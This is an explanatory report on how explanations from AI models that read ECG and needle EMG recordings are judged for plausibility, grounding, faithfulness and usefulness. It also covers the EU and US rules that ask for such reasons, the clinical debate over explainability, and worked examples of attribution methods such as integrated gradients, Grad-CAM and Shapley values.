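# Explanations from AI models that read heart and muscle recordings: what is asked of them and how their quality is tested

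## How heart and muscle recordings are read, and what counts as a good explanation

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. Cardiologists use it to find disturbances of the heart's rhythm (arrhythmias), faults in conduction and injuries to the heart muscle. An electromyogram (EMG) records the electrical activity of a muscle. To diagnose disease, doctors usually make this recording with a needle electrode inside the muscle. Neurologists use needle EMG when a patient is weak and the cause could lie either in the muscles or in the nerves that control them.

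AI models can classify both heart and muscle recordings. The model is usually a neural network, a program with many adjustable numbers (weights) that its developers fit to labelled recordings. It takes in a signal and outputs a label, but a doctor cannot tell from the weights why it chose that label. Developers have responded with explanations, which here means any reason that a model or an added method gives for a label. Some explanations colour the stretch of signal that mattered most. Others are paragraphs written by a language model, and some developers now train models on a score for what they write. A fluent paragraph about irregular heartbeats may describe the patient correctly but have played no part in producing the label, or it may fit a different patient instead. Telling these cases apart takes some knowledge of how people read the recordings and a few exact terms for the ways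 an explanation can be good.

### Reading an ECG

Each heartbeat normally starts with an electrical impulse in the wall of the right atrium. The impulse spreads across both atria, the small upper chambers of the heart, passes through a narrow junction and then runs through the ventricles, the large lower chambers that pump blood to the lungs and the body. The tracing shows each beat as three deflections. The P wave, a low bump, comes from the atria as they activate. The QRS complex, a tall and narrow spike whose upward peak is the R wave, comes from the ventricles as they activate and normally lasts 80 to 100 milliseconds (ms). The T wave, broader and lower, comes from the ventricles as they recover.

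Much of the reading consists of measuring the time between these marks. The PR interval runs from the start of the P wave to the start of the QRS complex, so it shows how long the impulse takes to travel from the atria to the ventricles. It is normally 120 to 200 ms, and a longer one points to slow conduction between the chambers. The RR interval is the time from one R peak to the next, or one whole cycle. Dividing 60,000 by the RR interval in milliseconds gives the heart rate in beats per minute.

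A lead is the voltage between two electrodes, or between one electrode and a combination of others, plotted over time. Lead I runs from shoulder to shoulder, and lead II from the right arm to the left leg. A standard ECG has twelve leads, six from the limbs and six (V1 to V6) from the chest, and the same beat has a different shape in each. Readers compare leads because a change that appears in only one may come from a loose electrode. Wang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe the clinical routine as marking events, measuring intervals and heights, judging signal quality and reconciling disagreements between leads before making any decision. They also warn that swapped leads can produce a believable tracing with worthless measurements.

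Atrial fibrillation is a good rhythm to practise on. The atria stop contracting in a coordinated way, and impulses reach the ventricles at irregular moments. On the ECG, Van Gelder, Rienstra and colleagues (2024), in *2024 ESC Guidelines for the management of atrial fibrillation*, define it by the absence of discernible, regular P waves together with irregular activation of the ventricles, which leaves the RR intervals without a specific pattern. Here are six consecutive RR intervals, in milliseconds, from each of three invented recordings:

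- Recording A: 742, 758, 750, 736, 754, 760
- Recording B: 640, 910, 520, 780, 1050, 600
- Recording C: 750, 750, 480, 1020, 750, 750

The RR intervals in all three recordings average 750 ms, or 80 beats per minute, so heart rate can't tell them apart. In A, neighbouring intervals never differ by more than 18 ms, which is a normal steady rhythm. In B, they differ by at least 260 ms, with no visible pattern. C is also irregular, but only where a single beat came early and a pause made up for it. A program that flagged every recording with a wide spread of RR intervals would flag C along with B.

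So the reader checks the P waves. In C, an ordinary P wave precedes each of the normal beats. In B there are no P waves, and small irregular waves, called fibrillatory waves, run along the baseline instead. According to *A Classification and Prediction Hybrid Model Construction with the IQPSO-SVM Algorithm*, fibrillatory waves occur 350 to 600 times a minute, have an amplitude of roughly 0.05 to 0.50 millivolts, show best in leads V1 and II, and are easy to confuse with noise. Six intervals are also too few for a diagnosis, since they cover only 4.5 seconds. *Statistical and Diagnostic Properties of pRRx Parameters in Atrial Fibrillation Detection* gives the usual requirement as a complete 12-lead ECG of at least 8 to 10 seconds, or an episode of at least 30 seconds on a single strip.

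*A Picture is Worth A Thousand Numbers* (Liu, Liu and Prakash, 2024), which tests language models on signals, lists five signs that doctors combine to identify atrial fibrillation: a completely irregular rhythm, missing P waves, no flat baseline, QRS complexes usually shorter than 120 ms, and fibrillatory waves. Three of these (the P waves, the baseline and the fibrillatory waves) describe the same disorder in the atria. An explanation that mentions all three sounds better supported than one that mentions only the P waves, but it adds little independent evidence.

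### Reading a needle EMG

The basic element here is the motor unit, which consists of one nerve cell in the spinal cord, its long fibre (the axon) and all the muscle fibres that the axon supplies. When the nerve cell fires, its muscle fibres fire almost together, and a nearby needle picks up their combined signal as a single waveform, the motor unit potential. *Advanced Bioelectrical Signal Processing Methods* describes a typical motor unit potential as having two or three phases (swings to one side of the baseline or the other), a duration of about 3 to 15 ms and an amplitude of 100 to 300 microvolts (µV).

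The examiner first checks the signal from the relaxed muscle, which the equipment plays over a loudspeaker and shows on a screen. Merck Manuals' *Electromyography and Nerve Conduction Studies* explains that resting muscle is normally silent. Fibrillation potentials at this stage are abnormal. They come from single muscle fibres that fire on their own, often because they have lost their nerve supply, and are unrelated to atrial fibrillation. The patient then tenses the muscle slightly, and the examiner moves the needle to sample individual motor unit potentials, noting their size, duration and shape. As the effort grows, more motor units become active, which is called recruitment. At full effort, the potentials overlap and fill the screen.

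Muscle disease and old nerve damage affect a motor unit's electrical potential differently because the potential is roughly the sum of the signals from the unit's muscle fibres. If ten fibres of one unit lie within range of the needle and each contributes 20 µV, the potential measures 200 µV. In a myopathy, a disease of the muscle itself, fibres drop out of the unit. If five are left, the potential falls to 100 µV, and it also gets shorter because fewer signals are spread over time. In nerve damage, some axons die, and over time the surviving axons grow branches to the muscle fibres that have lost their nerve supply, so each surviving unit gets bigger. If ten fibres within range become thirty, the potential rises to 600 µV, and it lasts longer because signals from a larger, more scattered set of fibres arrive further apart. Real fibres do not add up so neatly, since they fire slightly out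 of step and the nearest ones dominate, but the potential still tends to shrink in myopathy and grow after old nerve damage.

Recruitment changes for related reasons. In myopathy, each weakened motor unit produces little force, so the patient needs many of them even for a slight effort. After nerve damage, few units remain, so their signals never fill the screen. The table shows the textbook patterns, with invented values for the potentials.

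| | Healthy muscle | Myopathy | Long-standing nerve damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| At rest | Silent | Silent, or fibrillation potentials | Fibrillation potentials, sometimes silent in old disease |
| Typical potential | 200 µV, 10 ms | 100 µV, 6 ms | 600 µV, 18 ms |
| Recruitment | More units as effort grows | Many units at slight effort | Few units even at full effort |

The neurophysiologist Fritz Buchthal made this kind of reading quantitative in the last century. According to EANpages, he and his colleagues measured 20 to 40 potentials from different sites in a muscle and compared the averages with those of healthy people of the same age. Biopsies broadly support the mechanism. In *Muscle Biopsy and Electromyography Correlation*, Naddaf, Milone and colleagues (2018) graded tissue and EMG findings from the same muscle, usually on opposite sides of the body, in 100 patients. Short potentials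 were associated with wasted, dying and regenerating fibres, and long ones with clusters of fibres of the same type, which are a sign of new nerve branches.

But the same biopsies don't all fit the table. Of the nineteen patients with long potentials, seven had the tissue features of an inclusion body myopathy, a muscle disease. Some doctors take long potentials in a myopathy as a sign that the disease is long-standing, but Naddaf and colleagues found no support for that. Fibrillation potentials were no more specific, occurring with inflammation, dying fibres, scarring and loss of nerve supply.

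Recordings also vary with the stage of the disease. *What Good Is EMG to the Patient and Practitioner?* (Smith, 2003) says that only the subtlest changes are visible for the first 10 to 14 days after a sudden nerve injury. Fibrillation potentials can then appear, but large potentials appear only after the surviving axons have branched. A recording from the first week and one from a year later can therefore look like different illnesses. For muscle disease, *Electromyography varies by stage in inclusion body myositis* reports potentials suggestive of muscle disease in the biceps of 6 of 14 early-stage patients and 7 of 12 late-stage patients. Potentials suggestive of nerve disease appeared in the biceps of 3 of 14 early-stage patients and 1 of 12 late-stage patients. In the triceps, the nerve-like pattern was more common in the late stage (3 of 10 patients) than in the early stage (1 of 11).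 The groups are too small for either trend to carry much weight on its own, but the mixture of muscle-like and nerve-like patterns is real.

Smith concludes that virtually no EMG waveform identifies a specific disease, and that the findings must be read alongside the patient's history, examination and other tests. *Beyond Biomarkers* takes the same view of inflammatory muscle disease in the era of genetic tests and muscle scans. This limits what any explanation drawn from one EMG recording can establish. For example, inferring nerve disease from long potentials is good textbook reasoning, but it would be wrong in a patient with inclusion body myositis.

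### The forms an explanation can take

Suppose a model has labelled recording B as atrial fibrillation. An attribution method estimates which points of the signal mattered most to the label, and a heat map colours them. The map might colour the stretch just before each QRS complex. A cardiologist would probably conclude that the model had responded to the missing P wave, but it could equally have responded to the fibrillatory waves or to electrical noise there. *Signal or noise?* (Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, in which colour on a T wave could refer to its height, its shape or the QT interval (the time from the start of the QRS complex to the end of the T wave).

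A counterfactual explanation is a version of the signal, changed so that the model would label it differently. For B, it might be the same tracing with evenly spaced beats and P waves restored. With ordinary clinical data, a counterfactual can be a single sentence. *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek, 2020) cites one from a diabetes model, which gave the insulin level at which a patient's risk score would have been 0.51. With an ECG, the counterfactual is another waveform, and someone has to compare it with the original and name the difference. The model that generates the altered signal can also introduce changes of its own.

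An explanation by similar case shows another recording next to the patient's, either a real one or a typical example the model has learned. The comparison helps if the doctor can see how the two are alike.

Measured features are numbers with units, such as the RR intervals above or the duration of the QRS complex. Wang and colleagues want systems to base their decisions on such measurements, each tied to a time and a lead, so that anyone can repeat the procedure and get the same value. The measurements are the reason for a label when a rule computes the label from them. But if a network has already produced the label from the raw signal and a second program then adds the measurements, they describe the patient without explaining how the network reached its label.

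The last form is the rationale, a written explanation that a language model produces along with its label. It can mention any of the things above, as well as the patient's history or a guideline. Arends and colleagues sort ECG explanations into six levels. Level 0 is a bare label, level 1 a heat map, level 2 the effect of altering the signal, level 3 named features such as "ST-segment elevation in V2", and level 4 a causal argument. Level 5 is an account like an expert's, which draws on context and literature. Because the levels reflect how much detail an explanation gives and not whether it is true, a language model can write a level 5 paragraph about a recording that it has misread.

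### Four properties that come apart

Here is an invented rationale: "Atrial fibrillation. The RR intervals range from 520 to 1050 ms without a repeating pattern, and no P waves precede the QRS complexes."

An explanation is plausible if it looks right to a reader who knows the field. This is a weak test, because a cardiologist could agree that an explanation looks right without having seen the recording. Arends and colleagues object to judging heat maps from a handful of attractive examples, because doing so treats an explanation that looks right as one that deserves trust.

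An explanation is grounded if its statements about the signal are true of that signal. The rationale is grounded for recording B, where the shortest interval is 520 ms, the longest is 1050 ms, and there are no P waves. It reads just as well beside recording C but is not grounded there, because the intervals run from 480 to 1020 ms and most of the beats have P waves. A reader can check this by measuring the recording, without knowing anything about the model.

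Even for recording B, the rationale may not be faithful, meaning that it may not reflect what led the model to its label. For example, the hospital that supplied the training data might have recorded most of its patients with atrial fibrillation on one ward, with an old machine that left a faint hum in the signal, and the network might have learned to respond to the hum. The rationale would then describe the patient correctly without explaining the label, and the next patient on that ward would get the same label even with a perfectly regular heartbeat. One way to test for this is to space the beats evenly and restore the P waves in the signal, while leaving the hum, and see whether the label changes.

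An explanation can also be faithful without being grounded. Suppose a patient's RR intervals cover the same range because of frequent premature beats, and the P waves are present but very low. The network fails to detect the P waves and produces its label for that reason, together with the irregular beats. The rationale then describes the model's reasoning accurately but is wrong about the heart. A faithful explanation can even be more useful because it looks absurd. Markus and colleagues describe a pneumonia risk model, simple enough for people to inspect, in which asthma appeared to lower the risk of death. Doctors would find this implausible, and the developers were able to correct it because they could see it in the model.

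An explanation is useful if it improves the decisions of the people who see it. For recording B, a grounded and faithful rationale may be no use to a cardiologist who noticed the irregular rhythm within a second. The false rationale about the patient with low P waves might help, because a doctor can check for P waves, find them and reject the label. If nobody checks on a busy night, the patient may start blood-thinning treatment for a condition he does not have. Since the same text can help or harm depending on whether a doctor checks it, judging its usefulness requires comparing decisions made with and without it.

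Markus and colleagues divide the subject differently, into interpretability and fidelity, and Arends and colleagues adopt their criteria for judging ECG heat maps. Interpretability requires clarity (a single rationale, and a similar one for similar cases) and parsimony (a compact form). Fidelity requires completeness (enough information to work out the model's output from the input) and soundness (a true account of the model). The invented rationale is parsimonious, and it has clarity if the next ten seconds of the same patient's rhythm produce much the same text. It is not complete, since it gives no threshold for how irregular a rhythm must be before the label changes. Heat maps are not complete either, since Markus and colleagues class attribution methods as partial explanations.

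Soundness is close to what "faithful" means here. Clarity and parsimony concern the reader, but an explanation can have both and still be implausible, as the rule about asthma was. None of the four criteria covers whether the explanation is true of the patient. This omission matters little for a heat map, because a patch of colour contains no statement about the waveform that could be false, but it matters more for a rationale, which consists of such statements.

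Another reason to apply the criteria carefully to language models is that Markus and colleagues treat soundness as guaranteed when a model serves as its own explanation. They include models trained to provide explanations in that class. The guarantee holds for a short list of rules, because the rules compute the answer, but not for a language model that writes a rationale, even though the same network produces the text and the label. The label can depend on hum in the recording while the text describes the P waves.

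## Why laws, regulators and clinicians ask for reasons

Neither the European Union nor the United States has a general rule that ECG software must give a reason for each label. EU law will require that doctors be able to interpret and overrule the output of such software. A US law exempts some medical software from regulation if doctors can review the basis for its recommendations, but the exemption does not cover software that analyses an ECG. Much of the pressure for explanations therefore comes from official recommendations and clinicians. Some philosophers and computer scientists think this pressure is misplaced.

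### European law

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, reserves most of its duties for "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it has a use listed in Annex III, such as hiring, border control or access to essential services. It can also be high-risk because it belongs to a product that is already regulated under an EU safety law listed in Annex I, such as the Medical Device Regulation. According to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, only a narrow group of devices, which manufacturers may certify themselves, can fall outside the high-risk class. Software that diagnoses arrhythmias will seldom belong to that group.

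The European Commission's *Article 13*, the current text of the transparency rule, requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. *Recital 72*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives the reason as the opacity and complexity of certain systems. Developers must also supply instructions that cover the intended purpose, the tested accuracy and the circumstances that could reduce it. The wording on explanations is much weaker, since the instructions must describe the system's ability "to provide information that is relevant to explain its output" only "where applicable". A developer whose network outputs only a label has no such ability to describe, but would still have to show that doctors can interpret the label. Clear instructions with honest accuracy figures might be enough for that.

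The human oversight rule in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people who supervise the system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, and reverse or ignore that output. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine proposes. The article refers to "the interpretation tools and methods available" without naming any, so a heat map could count as one. It sets no test of whether such a tool is faithful to the model.

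The Act gives a right to an explanation only to the person affected by a decision, who in a hospital would be the patient. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, that person can ask the organisation using the system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The European consumer organisation BEUC campaigned for this right. Its *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that people cannot challenge a mistaken or discriminatory decision about, say, credit or insurance if they don't know the reasons for it.

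But the right covers only the systems in Annex III. ECG software that is high-risk because it is a medical device comes under Annex I, so patients whose ECGs it reads do not get this right. Emergency care may be an exception, since Annex III includes systems for the triage of emergency patients. IPN's *EU "Digital Omnibus on AI"* notes that some medical devices may fall under that annex. A program that used ECGs to decide which emergency department patients a doctor sees first could fall under both annexes.

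The high-risk duties do not yet apply to any of this software, because an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in the products under Annex I. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* lists medical devices under the later date, so that date applies to most ECG software.

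Device makers had hoped to avoid most of these duties. In December 2025, Osborne Clarke reports, the Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of Annex I where the Act applies only to a limited extent. The European Parliament wanted the same move in the Digital Omnibus, but the final compromise left it out. MedTech Europe, the industry association, describes the outcome in its *AI Digital Health Newsletter* as parallel requirements under the AI Act and the device rules. The overlap may still shrink. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes a new power for the Commission to limit the Act's duties where a sector's own law has equivalent requirements for AI.

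Patients may also have a right under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). If a decision rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects, the person subject to it can ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. AlgoSoc concludes that Article 86 matters only where this older right does not already provide an explanation.

The EU's Court of Justice interpreted the GDPR right on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this requirement. It might be enough to tell her how much different personal data would have changed the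 result. If a company claims trade secrecy, it must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

The Court required an account of what was "actually applied", which is a faithful explanation in the sense used here, and suggested a counterfactual as one way of giving it. A counterfactual for a credit score is easy to understand, since it may be a higher income, but for an ECG it is another waveform, which most patients could not read. The right to an explanation will also rarely apply to ECGs, because the decision is not solely automated when a cardiologist reads the tracing, considers the label and makes the diagnosis. It is less clear whether the right applies where staff routinely follow the label. In another credit case, C-634/21 (2023), the Court treated a score as an automated decision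 in itself if a lender draws strongly on it.

### American guidance

In 2016 the US Congress exempted software from regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse a medical image, signal or pattern; it must work with medical information about a patient or from the literature; it must support a professional's decision; and it must let that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations. Explanations can help software meet the fourth condition, but they do not exempt software that analyses ECGs. The Food and Drug Administration, which enforces the law, reissued its guidance on 29 January 2026. The guidance treats an ECG waveform as a pattern, so software that analyses one fails the first condition (FDA, 2026).

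The FDA counts even the measurement of repeated QRS complexes as analysis. Several of its examples concern atrial fibrillation, and two of them use fewer RR intervals than the six listed for recording B in the previous section.

| What the software does | Status according to the FDA |
|---|---|
| Detects atrial fibrillation in an ECG waveform | Medical device |
| Diagnoses atrial fibrillation from five successive RR intervals in the patient's record | Medical device |
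| Uses the same five intervals to flag a possible irregularity and recommend more tests | Medical device |
| Ranks treatment options after a report from a portable ECG recorder has given the diagnosis | Can be exempt, if it meets the other conditions |

The same applies to EMG. One of the FDA's examples of a device uses abdominal EMG and other signals to time a caesarean section. The FDA's definition of a signal also includes measurements from within the body, which fits a needle electrode. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a presentation by two FDA officials, also gives arrhythmia detection as an example of software that fails the first condition.

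Meeting the fourth condition cannot free ECG software from regulation, but the FDA's advice on how to meet it describes in detail what doctors need to review the basis for a recommendation. The agency recommends a plain-language description of the method, the data behind it and the results of clinical validation. It also wants doctors to see each patient's inputs, any missing or corrupted values, and how the logic applied to that patient. In one of its examples, a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram fails partly because it tells the doctor nothing about the key variables behind the recommendation. The FDA also says that software for urgent decisions does not meet the condition, because a doctor in a hurry is unlikely to have time for a review and is more prone to automation bias. By that reasoning, an explanation is least useful in emergencies such as a suspected heart attack.

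All of this is advice on how to satisfy a statute, and the FDA states that "should" in its guidance means a recommendation. For software that counts as a device, the agency's main statement on explanations is also voluntary. The FDA's *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, written with the Canadian and British regulators, asks manufacturers to communicate a device's intended use, development, performance "and, when available, logic", meaning how the device reached a result. According to MedTech Dive's summary of the principles, a device is explainable if it can describe this logic, and the regulators accept that some devices cannot.

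### What doctors would do with a reason

A reason can help a doctor catch a program's mistakes. *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence* (Lobodzinski and Piotrowicz, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which 39% of automatically interpreted ECGs had been misinterpreted, with both missed and false findings. The paper cites this as evidence about the rule-based programs common in hospitals, so the figure does not measure the accuracy of neural networks. Such errors are why a doctor reads the tracing again, and a reason can direct that second reading. If a program wrongly labels recording C as atrial fibrillation and adds "no P waves", the doctor knows to look for P waves and can see that they are there.

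Doctors also have to combine a model's result with other findings. *Artificial intelligence in pediatric arrhythmias* (Jia, Zhu and Lv, 2026) gives the example of Brugada syndrome, a rare inherited disorder that can cause sudden death. Its typical ECG pattern comes and goes, sometimes appearing only during a fever, so a model that reads a resting ECG between episodes will miss the disease. A doctor told "no Brugada syndrome" could be falsely reassured, but one told "the typical pattern is absent from this recording" could still consider another ECG when the child has a fever. In needle EMG, a doctor can weigh "long potentials" against other signs of inclusion body myositis, but can do much less with the label "nerve disease" alone.

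Another hope is that explanations will expose a model that relies on artefacts. Chen, Huang and Hou (2026), in *Translational maturity of artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography varies across cardiovascular diseases*, warn that ECG models may exploit differences in recording devices, filtering, demographics or the practices of a particular hospital. An explanation can reveal this only if it is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model produced its label. An explanation can help a doctor catch a wrong label without being faithful, because the doctor can check a statement about the P waves against the recording even if that statement played no part in producing the label.

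The doctor who signs a report is responsible to the patient for it. If she doesn't know why a program disagrees with her, she will struggle to justify either following or overruling it. But a hospital can also use an explanation to shift blame from the developer to the doctor. It may treat the explanation as proof that she could have spotted the error, even if she had only thirty seconds to read it.

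When researchers ask doctors, most say they want explanations. *Physician understanding, explainability, and trust in a hypothetical machine learning risk calculator* (Diprose, Buist and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey in which physicians saw a diagnostic dilemma and three versions of a model's output, one of them without an explanation. Of those who replied, 88% preferred an explained version, though neither method of explanation influenced what they intended to do more than the other. Only 170 of the 1,315 physicians contacted completed the survey, and those interested in the subject were probably more likely to reply.

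Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019) interviewed clinicians in intensive care and emergency medicine for *What Clinicians Want*. The clinicians wanted to know which patient features lay behind a prediction and when the model was likely to fail, largely so that they could justify their own decisions to colleagues and patients. Bienefeld, Boss and colleagues (2023), in *Solving the explainable AI conundrum by bridging clinicians' needs and developers' goals*, followed 112 developers and clinicians who were jointly designing an AI system with explanations. The developers wanted to understand the model, while the clinicians wanted output that made clinical sense, which they compared with the patient in front of them. In this report's terms, the clinicians wanted plausible and grounded explanations, and the developers wanted faithful ones. A product could therefore fully satisfy the clinicians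 even if its explanations did not reveal that the model relied on hum in the recording.

### Whether accuracy is enough

The philosopher Alex John London argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that medicine has never insisted on knowing how a treatment works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood its mechanism, and lithium helped patients with mood disorders while its mechanism remained unclear. Confident theories about mechanisms have often supported treatments that turned out to be useless or harmful. Where causal knowledge is this unreliable, London thinks verifying that a system is accurate matters more than explaining how it works, and that demanding explanations could deprive patients of the more accurate system. He also holds that developers must test the system empirically and that doctors should use it only for the task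 on which it passed those tests.

The comparison with drugs is imperfect because an aspirin tablet has the same composition in every hospital, whereas a network's input changes with the recording machine, the filter settings and the mix of patients. The results of a trial in one hospital may therefore not hold in the next. London could answer that this calls for more testing, not for explanations. Testing in each new setting would expose a drop in accuracy, but testing alone would not show the developer what to repair.

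Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) object on different grounds in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that patients benefit from a system only through what doctors do with its output, so a slightly less accurate model that doctors understand could lead to better care than a more accurate one that they ignore or misapply. Because this claim is about how doctors behave, testing it requires experiments that compare their decisions with and without explanations.

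Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) accept that understanding would be valuable but doubt that current methods provide it. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, they argue that doctors usually interpret an ambiguous heat map by assuming that the model noticed what a doctor would have noticed. The explanation can itself be wrong, and it comes with no guarantee for the individual patient. They would rather doctors relied on thorough validation and left explanation methods to developers and auditors, who can look for patterns across many cases. Jia and colleagues also warn against presenting explainability as a guarantee of clinical safety.

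Written rationales partly answer the objections to heat maps. They name the finding they refer to, such as an absent P wave, so the doctor doesn't have to guess it. But nothing ensures that the text is grounded in the recording or faithful to the model's reasoning, so the objection about missing guarantees applies to rationales at least as strongly as to heat maps.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019) that developers should use models whose actual computation people can follow, rather than build an opaque model and explain it afterwards. She argues that a separate explanation can't be entirely faithful, because one that matched the model in every case would be an equivalent model, and nobody would need the original. If the explanation matches in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the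 doctor does not know which cases those are. Rudin also disputes that interpretable models are generally less accurate, particularly where the data consist of meaningful, well-organised features.

Arrhythmias are a promising area for Rudin's proposal. A program could measure the RR intervals, search for P waves and apply a published rule, and that rule would be the true reason for the label. The program could still make mistakes, for example by missing low P waves, but a doctor could trace each one to a particular measurement. Raw signals are harder, because somebody has to know which features to measure. For images, Rudin proposes a network that compares parts of a new picture with typical parts it has learned. A similar design for ECGs would show which stretches of the signal the model had matched, but the doctor would still have to work out how they were alike.

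### Findings that no reader can see

Some ECG models detect conditions for which human readers know no reliable sign. The best-tested example is a low ejection fraction, which means the left ventricle pumps out too small a share of its blood with each beat. Doctors normally measure this with an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart. *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs* (Shaulian, Zeltser and Makaryus, 2026) describes a network that Attia and colleagues trained in 2019 on ECGs paired with echocardiograms from over 44,000 patients and tested on more than 52,000 others. The network detected 86.3% of the patients with an ejection fraction of 35% or less and correctly cleared 85.7% of the rest. Shaulian and colleagues write that a human reader cannot extract this information from the same tracing.

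A doctor can't check such a label by looking at the ECG again, and can no longer judge an explanation well by whether it looks right. A rationale for a low ejection fraction that lists only textbook signs can be true of the recording but leave out most of what the network used. If the network relied mainly on those signs, cardiologists could use them to make the diagnosis themselves. The problem is worse with models that estimate the risk of atrial fibrillation from an ECG with a normal rhythm. Recording A, with its steady intervals, could receive a high risk score, and a rationale that mentioned irregular beats or missing P waves would be false.

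The doctor can also check the label by ordering an echocardiogram. To decide whether to order one, she mainly needs to know how often a positive result is right. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 patients have a low ejection fraction. With the accuracy that Attia and colleagues reported, the network would flag about 17 of them, along with 140 of the other 980, so roughly one positive result in nine would be correct. That is acceptable for deciding who gets a harmless scan but not for starting treatment. In EAGLE, a randomised trial in primary care, clinicians who received the results of such a model diagnosed more new cases of low ejection fraction within 90 days. Shaulian and colleagues say it remains uncertain whether patients were better off in the long run.

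This is the strongest support for London's argument, but it depends on the accuracy holding up elsewhere. Chen and colleagues list a 2021 study, also led by Attia, in which a network looking for the same condition found only 26.9% of the affected patients. Part of the difference comes from a stricter threshold, since the network correctly ruled out the condition in 97.4% of the others. The threshold does not explain all of it, because the area under the curve was also lower, at 0.82 against 0.93 in the earlier study. This measure is the probability that a model scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, and it does not depend on the threshold. Shaulian and colleagues also cite a European test in which a model did worse in patients with a fast heart rate, atrial fibrillation or wide QRS complexes. A warning that the patient belongs to one of these groups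 would help a doctor more than a coloured waveform would.

Faithful explanations matter more to the developer when doctors can't check a model's output against the tracing, as they can with arrhythmias. If a model wrongly reports atrial fibrillation, a cardiologist can catch the error by finding ordinary P waves. But nobody would notice from the tracing that a model for low ejection fraction was responding to the patient's age or the make of the recording machine. An echocardiogram can correct an individual error within days. No such test exists for a prediction that atrial fibrillation will develop years from now, so the doctor can only monitor the patient's rhythm.

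## Tests of heat maps and altered signals on ECG classifiers

A developer who suspects that a network responds to the recording machine rather than the heart will usually start with a heat map. The many attribution methods for computing its colours can produce very different maps for the same network and ECG. In tests on ECG networks, most methods have found points that affect the network's output. But the maps change when a developer retrains the network, and some keep part of their pattern even after researchers replace everything the network learned with random numbers.

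### How the methods assign importance

An ECG network turns a list of voltages into a score, such as 0.97 for atrial fibrillation. One lead recorded for ten seconds at 500 samples a second gives 5,000 voltages. The simplest attribution method computes each voltage's gradient, which is the rate at which the score would change if that voltage changed slightly and the others stayed the same. If raising the voltage at one point by 0.01 millivolts (mV) would raise the score by 0.002, the gradient there is 0.2 per mV. The software computes the gradients for all points in a single backward pass through the network, then colours each point by the size of its gradient. The result, called a saliency map, tends to be noisy. A variant called SmoothGrad makes many copies of the ECG, adds random noise to each and averages their saliency maps.

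A gradient measures sensitivity, which can differ from importance. Suppose a network's score rises linearly with the height of the R wave, from 0 for a flat line to 1 at 1 mV, and stays at 1 for anything taller. If a patient's R wave is 2 mV tall, a slight change in its height doesn't change the score, so the gradient is zero even though the score depends entirely on the wave.

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed in 2017, avoids this by starting from a reference signal, often a flat line, and turning it into the patient's ECG in small steps. The software computes the gradient at each step. The importance of point i is then

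IGᵢ = (xᵢ − rᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂f(r + α(x − r)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

where x is the ECG, r the reference signal, f the network's score and α the fraction of the way from r to x. In words, it is the average gradient along the way, multiplied by the difference between the point's voltage and the reference. For the 2 mV wave, the gradient is 1 per millivolt over the first half of the way and 0 over the second half. That averages 0.5, and 0.5 × 2 = 1, so the wave gets full credit for the score. The importances of all the points add up to the difference between the score for the ECG and the score for the reference.

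Integrated gradients multiplies each point's average gradient by the point's difference from a reference signal. If the reference is flat at zero, a point on the zero line gets zero importance, however the network uses it. This is a problem for ECGs because the stretch where a P wave is missing lies close to that line. A network could detect atrial fibrillation entirely from missing P waves, and the heat map would still leave that stretch almost uncoloured.

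Grad-CAM works on convolutional networks, whose layers consist of filters that each respond to a particular pattern. Each filter outputs a track showing where in the ECG its pattern occurs. Grad-CAM weights each track from a late layer by the average gradient of the score with respect to that track. It then adds up the weighted tracks, sets negative totals to zero and stretches the result to the length of the ECG. Suppose one filter responds to wide QRS complexes and has a weight of 0.6, while another responds to P waves and has a weight of −0.4. At a QRS complex where the track values are 0.9 and 0.1, the total is 0.54 − 0.04 = 0.50, which produces strong colour. At a P wave where they are 0 and 0.8, the total is −0.32, which becomes zero. Evidence against the label therefore stays uncoloured. The colour also covers broad stretches, because late layers usually divide the signal into only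 a few time steps.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. For an ECG, the players are parts of the signal and the winnings are the network's score. Suppose a network gives an ECG with irregular beats and no P waves a score of 0.9 for atrial fibrillation. The score drops to 0.3 if the beats are evened out, to 0.5 if P waves are restored, and to 0.1 if both changes are made. Starting from 0.1, the irregularity adds 0.4 if it comes first and 0.6 if it comes after the missing P waves, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.5. The missing P waves add 0.2 or 0.4, depending on the order, so their Shapley value is 0.3. A signal with thousands of points has too many possible orders to try them all, so in practice the software samples some of them.

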